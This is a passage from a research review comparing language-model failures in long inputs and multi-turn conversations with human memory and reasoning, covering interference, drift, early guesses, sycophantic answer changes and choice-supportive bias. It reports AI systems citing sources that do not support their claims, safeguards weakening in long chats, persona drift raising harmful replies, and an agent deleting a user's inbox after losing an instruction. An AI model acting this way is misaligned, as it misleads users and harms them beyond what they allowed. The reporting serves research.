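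Instructions did little to help models. Telling them to forget all previous updates to a category improved accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and made one model worse. The wrong answers clustered around values just before the instruction, so it seems to have drawn the models towards the updates they were told to forget. Asking a model to first work out where the answer would be worked no better. Models could correctly state that the answer was at the end and still get it wrong.

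The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end. In it, a user asked for the current values, an assistant supplied made-up ones, and the user announced a new set of updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The effect is a little like the recovery Wickens found, since both depend on a boundary between old and new material. But here the material itself stayed the same, and accuracy still declined as updates accumulated. The break also weakens the model's recall of everything before it, including facts that a user may still need.

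Interference is therefore one of the better matches with human forgetting. Models and people make the same kind of error, and in both it increases with the number of competing items and is reduced by a boundary. However, instructing models to forget failed, which is evidence against a shared mechanism.

Reasoning didn't solve the problem in these models. With more than 12 updates, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was based on. But the tests ended in May 2025, and an assistant that can run code could now find the latest values with a short script.

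### Length without distraction

In the experiments so far, a model might fail because it can't find the right passage. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models still fail when they can find it. They split ordinary test problems into the information and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. Separately, they asked the model to recite the whole problem, and counted the recitation as correct only if every token matched.

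With essays added as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. The essays might have been distracting, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. In one example, the problem gives x1 as 100, x2 as equal to x1, and x3 as x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 was 100, then wrote that it couldn't work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

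They also blocked all attention to the filler, leaving only a gap in the position numbers. The table shows accuracy with no gap and with a 30,000-token gap.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97% → 47% | 66% → 32% |
| School mathematics | 86% → 67% | 65% → 49% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% → 42% | 54% → 42% |
| Writing short programs | 57% → 7% | 35% → 27% |

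This result is evidence that attention spreading over too many tokens isn't the only cause of long-text failures, since the filler here received no attention. The two models had only the tokens they needed, but those tokens were further apart. Distance can't fully explain the failures either, because accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the researchers put the blank spaces first and kept the information right next to the question. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models with a bias related to position.

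The argument has a gap because the model recited the problem in one run and solved it in another. Perfect recitation shows that the model could retrieve the information, but not that it did so while solving the problem. Models that could restate a rule they had just broken showed the same difference between stating information and using it.

Human forgetting is not much like this. A person who read an arithmetic problem and then turned over a stack of blank pages before reaching the question might well forget the numbers, but if they could still recite the problem perfectly, the blank pages would not usually make them get the sum wrong. If there is a human parallel, it is in attention or reasoning rather than memory.

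The larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly, and its scores fell by seven points in school mathematics and one point on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 scored six points higher in mathematics with the spaces than without them. The researchers didn't test how well these models could recite the problems, partly because the models sometimes refused.

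The remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant information, then solve the problem in a fresh, short input that contains only the copy and the question. With an original input of about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. On a set of questions about long collections of documents, GPT-4o gained up to four points. Du and colleagues warn that the method requires accurate copying, which is difficult when the information is scattered or hard to recognise.

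*Context Rot* contains a similar comparison for chat histories. The models answered 306 questions about past conversations, using either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or an extract of about 300 tokens with only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extract. Reasoning improved the results with both versions, but a gap remained. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. With the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates weren't there, although they were. The test is realistic, but the full history is longer, contains similar passages and has to be searched, so the results can't show which of these differences made the models do worse.

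### Twelve facts over 200 turns

If models forgot as people do, they might gradually lose facts from the start of a conversation. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, December 2025) tested this by giving a model 12 facts or rules in the first message, such as a project's code name. Each later message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text, followed by a request for a summary or for an answer that depended on the 12 facts.

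The researchers found no decay. DeepSeek's model still retained all 12 facts after 200 turns, and GPT-4o retained all 12 after 142, when they stopped for lack of time. When a message tried to change the project's name from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

The result is evidence against a general fading of early information, but the test was easy because the model often restated the facts in its replies, which usually left a recent copy near the end of the text. People also keep information in mind by repeating it, and Glanzer and Cunitz had participants count aloud to prevent this. In a harder test, the facts would appear only once, and the model would not be asked about them until the last turn.

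The repetition may also have hidden a loss of earlier text. Ma and Liu state that the conversations stayed within the context window, but by a common rule of thumb, 200 messages averaging 600 words come to about 160,000 tokens without the replies. That is more than many models could take at the time. If the first message did drop out, the model could have copied the facts from its own earlier summaries.

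The test also rewarded models for sticking to the oldest version of a fact, whereas Wang and Sun's test required the newest. A model that favoured early information would do well on the first test and badly on Wang and Sun's, so the results don't conflict. Remembering a fact among irrelevant paragraphs is also much easier than tracking a value that has changed 100 times.

### Which weaknesses remain in late 2026

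Neglect of the middle of a text has been the least persistent of these weaknesses. It was already absent from the needle test in *Context Rot* (2025), and training can greatly reduce it. Difficulty with questions that share no words with the answer has been more persistent, at least in small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) gives scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary task, finding the answer to a question in a collection of documents.

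| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, documents | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, documents | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

As the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, both models lost about a tenth of their score on the document task. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5 lost more than half and Qwen3 lost nearly seven-eighths. The paper's method, which adjusts the model's position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, but Qwen3's only to 8.3%. Because changing the position encoding helps even when the text stays the same, part of the problem must be how these models handle position.

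Gollapudi and colleagues found in 2026 that competition among similar passages also persists in small models. Length alone did little harm to GPT-4o even in 2025, at least up to 30,000 tokens. It may therefore matter less for today's best models, but their inputs can be more than 30 times that long.

These scores don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform. The experiments on near misses, outdated values and blank filler all used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer NoLiMa scores come from models with only a few billion weights. Anthropic warns that recall in current models also gets worse as the token count grows, but it doesn't say by how much.

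*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) sets out a more demanding test, with NoLiMa texts of up to a million characters. A model must answer and cite the sentence that supports its answer. In some versions, the text contains a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge, as a sentence placing the Kiasma museum in another city would. A model that went by the text would then connect Yuki with that city, while one that relied on what it learned in training would still connect Yuki with Helsinki.

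## Why models go wrong over long conversations

Models can go wrong long before a conversation fills the context window. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks either with every detail in one message or with the details spread over several. Spreading them out lowered scores by an average of 39%. Most conversations fitted within about 8,000 tokens and none needed more than 20,000, so weak recall from long inputs can't explain much of the drop.

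The tasks, taken from existing tests, were to write a Python function, query a database, issue commands to other software, solve a school maths problem, caption a table, or summarise documents with citations. The researchers used a language model to help split each instruction into pieces. The first piece gave the overall aim, and each later piece added a detail. GPT-4o mini then played the user, revealing at most one piece per message and choosing whichever best fitted the model's last reply. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Fifteen models worked through about 100 instructions for each task, ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

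Splitting an instruction might lose some of its meaning, so in a control condition the models received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. On average, they scored 95% as high as they did on the original instructions. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models in the study. Captions and summaries can earn partial credit.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
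|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 | 96 | 68 |
| Database queries | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Software commands | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| School maths | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Table captions | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| Summaries | 31 | 32 | 25 |

The scoring favoured the piecemeal version because it counted the best answer from any turn, which gave the models several attempts. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. Reasoning didn't prevent these losses, as o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%.

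Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German text two sentences at a time, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini translated it about as well as when they had the whole text from the start. A model can translate new sentences without changing its earlier translations, whereas a new detail about a program may require it to rewrite the whole program.

### The calories in Andrew's pastries

In one of the maths conversations, the user opens by asking for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries. Over the next five messages the user adds that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one, that a normal roll has 600 calories, and that a normal muffin has 450. The right answer is

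200 × 600/3 + 300 × 450/3 = 40,000 + 45,000 = 85,000

Llama 3.1 8B answered the first message before it had any of this information. It invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and gave calorie figures for each. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls, the model added them to its list as a fifth type, at an invented 85 calories each. When the user explained how mini pastries compare with normal ones, it recalculated the croissant. It eventually calculated the correct total for the rolls, 40,000 calories. Its last reply calculated 45,000 calories for the muffins and ended there.

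By then both numbers were in the conversation and the model only had to add them, but it was no longer working toward the total the user wanted.

The user in this conversation never objects to the croissant, as a real user probably would. The 2026 critique *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* attributes the losses to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to the model's lack of ability.

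Laban and colleagues confirm that their simulated user rarely corrected the model, and that the simulated user's instructions didn't encourage corrections. The objection is fair but limited, because the model could have asked which pastries Andrew had made.

The simulated users were also unusually thorough, supplying details until none were missing. Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore think their test understates the problem in ordinary use, though only a study with real users could settle that.

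### Less able or less reliable?

Because each model attempted each instruction ten times, the researchers could separate how well it did on a good run from how much its runs varied. They defined

aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A model that averages 60% over ten instructions might solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solve the tenth, which gives 90 for both. Real models were closer to the second case. When the details came out gradually, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A good run and a bad run on the same instruction were typically about 50 points apart.

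The definitions exaggerate this contrast somewhat. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores, so on tasks with only right and wrong answers, a model that solves an instruction in three runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100 on it. The success rate can therefore fall a long way without lowering aptitude, and the whole fall is then counted as unreliability. The result is still useful in practice, because a user whose conversation has gone badly has a decent chance of doing better by starting again.

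Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, most of which developers can remove by setting the temperature to zero. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 points to 3 when the model received the whole instruction at once. When it received one piece per message, unreliability stayed at about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Commercial models are never perfectly repeatable, even at temperature zero, and a one-token difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

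### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

All the models tended to give a complete answer before they had enough information, then build on it. Llama's invented croissant is an extreme case. In maths and programming, the only tasks where the timing varied much, models averaged 31% when their first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the last fifth. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Some instructions may make it more obvious that something is missing, and those may also be easier to solve.

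The length of the models' answers is another sign of the problem. Correct programs were 27% longer on average when models received the instruction piece by piece than when they received it whole. Longer replies were also associated with lower scores on five of the six tasks, perhaps because they leave room for more assumptions.

The best evidence comes from attempts to fix the problem. In one version, the user repeated all the earlier pieces with every new one. In another, the user told the model at the end that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every piece again. The table gives average scores on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

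| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Earlier pieces repeated every time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Full list at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the list at the end than with the single message in the top row, even though both contain the same information. Forgetting the details therefore can't be the whole problem. The difference must come from the conversation above the list, much of which is the model's own mistaken answers.

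Some forgetting probably occurs as well. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents with each message, only 8% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the second message, compared with 13% for the first and 20% for the last. This fits the known tendency of models to overlook material in the middle of their input, though these conversations were short enough that a model should have no difficulty finding anything in them.

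### Newer models and users who change their minds

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results on Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

Users change details as well as adding them. A follow-up paper, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), tested nine recent models on conversations with three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal that they are vegan, revise the location to Brooklyn, or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table. The researchers took problems from existing tests and invented earlier messages that could have led to each one. By the last message, the user's request always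 matches the original problem, so the original answer key still applies.

The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy. Each kind of change occurs twice, and the last row combines all six.

| Changes | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details revised | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
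| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revealing details gradually is the closest match to the earlier experiment. It lowered GPT 5.5's maths score by only three points, compared with 26 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in that experiment. Part of the difference is probably progress, but the newer conversations had only two reveals and used a different set of maths problems. In search, revealing details gradually still lowered the score by 19 points. The software results include only 50 tasks, so each task is worth two points and the apparent gain from revisions may well be chance.

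Three models scored zero on software repair after six changes, including GPT 5.1, which had scored 72% with a single message. These drops are poor evidence about memory, because Tack and colleagues attribute them to a limit of 100 tool calls per turn, nearly all of which the models used to search and read code. DeepSeek V3.2 had a limit of 200, and its score did not fall.

Task switches did the most damage in maths and database work. To find out whether the models were losing track of the request or just failing to act on it, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 after every turn what the user currently wanted, and another model judged its answers. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches. After a switch, the model often can't state the user's aim, whereas in the lapses that Zhu and Yuan studied, models could usually restate the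 rule they were about to break.

Telling the model the user's current aim only partly solves the problem. On database queries where the user switched aims twice, restating at every turn everything the user had asked for raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it was given a single message.

### Old topics and old mistakes

Language models are often distracted by the start of a conversation because everything said so far remains in the input, whether or not it still matters. People avoid this distraction when they forget how a conversation began.

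In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of unrelated conversations, so that the topic changed abruptly at a known point. At each user message, ten models had to judge whether the user was changing the subject and list the earlier messages that were still relevant. After a complete change of subject, that list should be empty. The researchers scored detection with F1, where 1 is perfect. It combines the share of real changes a model caught with the share of the changes it reported that were real.

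On conversations made of factual questions, o3 scored 0.97 at detecting changes of topic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.94, GPT-4o 0.70 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.62. At 88% of the real changes, Llama listed at least one old message as relevant. Even models that detected changes could still treat messages from the old topic as relevant. In casual chats, GPT-4o mini detected changes fairly well, at 0.81, but listed old messages as relevant at every change. Models also detected changes less well later in a conversation, though the decline was less steep for reasoning models.

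A phrase announcing the new topic raised Llama's score in the casual chats from 0.55 to 0.77. People often use such phrases ("by the way", "anyway"), presumably because listeners need them too. However, Sinha and colleagues did not test people, and they measured labels rather than the quality of replies. A model that wrongly marks an old message as relevant might still give a good answer.

Old mistakes can persist in the same way as old topics. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that starts from 950 questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then writes two follow-up questions based on the replies. Outside programming, models must cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looks up the source to check whether it exists and supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 made unsupported claims at an average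 rate of 60% across the four subjects, or 30% with web search. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 54% without web search and 38% with it.

With search, most of the references were real, but many didn't support the claims they were cited for. On research questions, GPT-5.2's references failed 6% of the time, but the content it attributed to them failed 52% of the time. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content, so its errors alone couldn't produce a 52% failure rate.

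In the subjects that required citations, errors became more frequent from the first reply to the third. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first reply appeared again later. This repetition may not account for the whole rise, since follow-up questions can also be harder. In programming, errors became less frequent over the three replies, which the researchers attribute to the questions narrowing from building something to fixing one function. The user's next question therefore matters as well as the model's earlier replies. Researchers could separate the two effects by correcting a wrong reference in the transcript and then asking the same follow-up question.

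### Does drift keep growing?

Researchers use the term context drift for the gradual version of these failures, in which a model's replies move away from the user's goal, the model's instructions or its earlier behaviour as the conversation goes on. They disagree about whether the drift continues indefinitely.

Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that models drift because their attention to their opening instructions weakens as the text grows. They gave two chatbots instructions, let them talk to each other, and found that Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted substantially from those instructions within eight rounds. They also showed that artificially strengthening attention to the instructions made the models more stable.

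Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue instead that drift levels off. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token, *q*, were from those of GPT-4.1, *p*, which served as a reference for behaviour consistent with the goal:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

The sum runs over every possible next token *y*. If both models assign the same probabilities, D is zero. If one gives 90% to "Dear" and 10% to "Hi" while the reference gives 50% to each, D is about 0.37. The researchers then described the change from one turn to the next as

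Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here *g* is the systematic tendency to drift, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. The most important term is *g*, which in the simplest case equals *a* + *bD*, where *D* is the model's distance from the goal. Each turn, *a* pushes the model away from the goal, and a negative *b* pulls it back more strongly the further it has drifted.

If a = 8, b = −0.4 and D starts at 10, then without the random part the next values are 14, 16.4 and 17.8. D settles at 20 (a / −b), where the push and the pull cancel out. Reminders that reduce D by an average of one point per turn lower that level to 17.5. If b is zero, there is no pull, and D grows by 8 every turn.

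The researchers tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2 7B. In one task, the models had to write three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user asked for an increasingly conversational style. In another, they played shop or airline customers, each with a goal. Drift fluctuated around a stable level instead of climbing. Reminders lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama.

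There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The estimate of *b* comes from plotting each change in D against the value before it. Pure noise also produces a negative slope in such a plot, because an unusually high value tends to come before a lower one, so the slope can't establish that anything pulls the model back. The bullet-point conversations lasted only eight turns, so slow growth could easily have gone unnoticed. GPT-4.1 received the same growing conversation, although with the original goal attached, so the measure would miss any drift that both models shared. A model can also settle at a stable level that is far from what the user asked for.

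The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. If attention spreads evenly, the opening instruction has 100 tokens and each turn adds 500, the instruction's share of attention is 17% after one turn, 4.8% after four and 2.4% after eight. The ninth turn lowers it by only 0.3 percentage points. Dilution alone would therefore have most of its effect early and then seem to stop. Both accounts also predict that reminders help, since a reminder puts another copy of the instruction near the end of the text. The average fall of 26% that Canaverde and colleagues found over 50 turns could be a slow decline or an early drop followed by a plateau.

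### Drifting out of character

The subject of a conversation also affects drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, released in January 2026, Christina Lu, Jack Lindsey and colleagues had three open models play hundreds of characters and compared the activations. The main direction of variation ran from the usual helpful assistant to characters such as ghosts and mystics. The researchers then tracked the models' positions along this direction during simulated conversations. Programming help kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations resembling therapy and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. This drift made harmful replies more likely, and limiting how far the activations could move reduced such replies while mostly preserving the models' abilities.

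The subject of a conversation may make such a difference because the model continues whatever kind of conversation it is given, as it learned to do in pretraining. In an intimate, troubled exchange, a businesslike assistant may no longer be the probable next speaker. Dilution of the opening instruction is a less likely explanation, because it can't easily account for the differences between subjects.

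OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in August 2025, writing that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The chatbot might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The model's weights stay fixed during a chat, so the training itself is intact and the accumulated conversation must be outweighing it. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the safeguards fail in this way.

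### Replacing the history with notes

If a model's own earlier replies cause much of the trouble, removing them should help. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then take the result to a new chat, which then has the user's details but none of the model's guesses.

*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) describes a way to do this automatically. The model keeps a short memory in ordinary language and rewrites it at every turn. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching the right answer at the end of conversations whose details arrive in pieces. On school maths problems, the method recovered up to 60 percentage points of the lost accuracy and worked better than training the model on the full history. It also helped on harder maths and long documents without further training.

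Condensing a conversation also led to the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox, so the method matters. A summariser not trained for the task may drop an instruction and keep a guess. Training on the final answer encourages the model to keep instructions and drop guesses, but only when those details affect the answer. A standing request such as "ask me before deleting anything" matters only when the model is about to delete something, so rewarding correct arithmetic wouldn't teach a model to keep it.

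### How people stay on track

People also begin with incomplete requests, and they rarely recall much of what was said. They manage by checking with each other as they go. Psychologists call the result common ground, meaning the knowledge both speakers know they share.

In a 1986 experiment by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, one person described a set of abstract shapes to another, who had to put matching cards in the same order without seeing the first person's cards. Each pair did this six times. The describer used about 41 words per shape the first time and about 8 the last time, because the pair had agreed on names for the shapes. They reached these names together, with one proposing a description and the other accepting it, questioning it or offering a better one.

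People often repair misunderstandings as they talk. A 2015 study of 12 languages by Mark Dingemanse and colleagues found that someone asked for clarification, with a question such as "Huh?" or "Who?", about once every 1.4 minutes. Being able to ask helps people understand each other. When Michael Schober and Clark repeated the task with the shapes in 1989, people who overheard every word but couldn't speak matched the shapes less accurately than the people taking part.

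Unlike an overhearer, Llama could have asked "Which pastries?" at any point in the pastry conversation, but models seldom ask such questions. Laban and colleagues cite research by Shaikh and colleagues on conversation logs, in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. When Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose by only one point. Its score rose by almost seven points in programming but fell by six in issuing software commands.

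Post-training is a more plausible cause of this difference than human writing, which is full of people asking each other what they mean. Raters usually compare single replies, and a full answer may look more helpful than a question, even when the question would lead to a better result three turns later. Exam-style grading has a similar effect because test questions normally contain everything needed to answer them, so a model trained this way gets little practice at working out what is missing.

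People also make unfounded assumptions about each other and can be slow to drop them, so the error may be human-like even if the rate isn't. But neither Laban and colleagues nor Tack and colleagues put people in the assistant's role, so there is no human score to compare with the 39%. Researchers could get one fairly easily by giving people the same pieces in the same chat window and counting how many ask about the pastries before they start adding up calories.

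## Do models hold to and abandon their answers as people do?

The chocolate croissant that Llama invented stayed in the calculation because nobody objected to it. When users do object, models often drop their answers, including correct ones. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten models questions from seven classification tasks, then asked the models whether they were sure. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). Models therefore seem to hold on to their early guesses too long and also to give up their answers too easily when users object, which would look like opposite faults in a person.

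### Showing and hiding the first answer

In July 2025, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London separated a model's tendency to hold to its answer from its tendency to abandon it. Gemma 3 12B first answered a two-option question about a town's latitude. It then received a message with advice from another language model, described as having an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and its accuracy. Its answer either matched Gemma's, contradicted it, or was replaced with "xx", which gave no information. Gemma could then keep or change its own answer.

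They also varied whether Gemma's own first answer was visible in the transcript or replaced with "xx". Gemma answered the same 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of advice, accuracy and display.

No one could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer and how sure they were of it. With Gemma, the researchers could measure token confidence at the first answer and then remove that answer from the transcript, so the model had no record of the answer or its confidence.

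Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When given opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. It changed roughly 12% of hidden ones, judging from the published averages, because its answers vary somewhat between attempts.

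Seeing its first answer also made Gemma more confident in it. When the advice was blank, confidence in that answer hardly changed on average if the answer was hidden, but rose by 21 percentage points if it was visible. Seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence about latitudes. Psychologists call it choice-supportive bias when people become more confident in an answer merely because they have already given it.

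### How far advice should move a belief

Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out how much the advice should have mattered. If *c* is the confidence in the first answer and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, opposing advice should change the confidence to

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in option *b*, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. Gemma's confidence in *b* should fall by 17 points, to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%. If the adviser picks *b* instead, Gemma's confidence should rise by 10 points, to 90%.

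When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. These ratios are averages over many questions, but in the example, the ratio for opposing advice would lower Gemma's confidence from 80% to 37%. Gemma would then switch to the other option, although its original answer was still more likely to be right.

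Bayes' rule also implies that a model should switch answers only if its confidence in the first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss on these questions, so its advice should have no effect. But when this adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70% accuracy.

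### Is the model just copying?

A model that only copied its visible answer would also seem to stick to it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes. They sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time. Copying alone would have preserved both equally often, so the model must have processed the question again. But it still kept about a quarter of the planted errors, and an easy task can't rule out some copying when the model is less sure.

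Models might also keep their visible answers because they rely more on text in the context window than on facts stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context window along with the first answer. The bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden.

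The bias disappeared when the prompt presented the first answer as another model's. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the original bias to a drive for self-consistency, but ordinary text prediction could produce the same result. In human writing, people usually stand by an answer they have just given and are freer to disagree with someone else's. A model that has learned this pattern would tend to keep one speaker's answers consistent, even if it had no motive to be right.

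### The comparison with people

Choice-supportive bias in people also depends on whose choice it was. In 2007 Linda Henkel and Mara Mather found that people's memories favoured whichever option they believed they had chosen, even when they had chosen the other. Kumaran and colleagues describe another 2007 experiment, in which people made an either-or judgment about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their first judgment. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind. This explanation is less convincing for a language model, which computes a probability for every option each time it answers.

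Gemma's reaction to contrary advice looks less human. People tend to seek out and favour information that supports what they already think (confirmation bias). They also give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, as Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people who had already judged a pair of faces were sceptical when an AI contradicted them. But people can overreact to advice too. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that people relied too much on overconfident advisers.

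People normally remember their first answer, so they are best compared with Gemma on the trials where its answer was visible. On those trials, opposing advice left Gemma about nine points too confident in its first answer. It still overreacted to the advice, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more. This would look like ordinary human stubbornness. The contrast with confirmation bias becomes clear only when the researchers hide the answer or subtract its effect. They did not give people the same questions and advice, so the size of the difference between people and Gemma is unknown.

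GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. The study's journal version, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted human tests of choice-supportive bias for 19 models. They found that models may also describe or rate options in ways that favour their first choice.

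More recent models still tend to keep their earlier answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model calls an action wrong in 80% of fresh attempts and acceptable in 20%. If its previous answer had no influence, a second attempt would reverse a verdict of "acceptable" 80% of the time. On 240 moral questions, the models reversed their verdicts far less often than this calculation predicts. When the researchers planted an earlier verdict that the model rarely gave on its own, reversals fell to about half the predicted rate, and to 40% or less when the verdict came with a rationale.

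### An essay about Putin

A model's earlier words may influence its opinions as well as its confidence. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and may change the beliefs to relieve it. In Harvard University's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns of the dangers but, instead of quitting, thinks of a grandmother who chain-smokes at 90. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view, and their view then shifts towards the essay's position. The shift is larger if they believe they chose to write the essay, perhaps because people told to write it can blame the instruction.

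In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then evaluate him. Its evaluations moved towards the position it had argued, by more than is typical in people, and moved further when the prompt gave it an apparent choice of which essay to write. The researchers interpret this as a "functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

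Cummins and colleagues objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that an essay changed GPT-4o's evaluations regardless of who had written it, which suggests that the model was responding to the prompt's content rather than to a conflict with its own behaviour. In a published reply, Lehr and colleagues deny treating the model as a person and say that new data refute the criticism.

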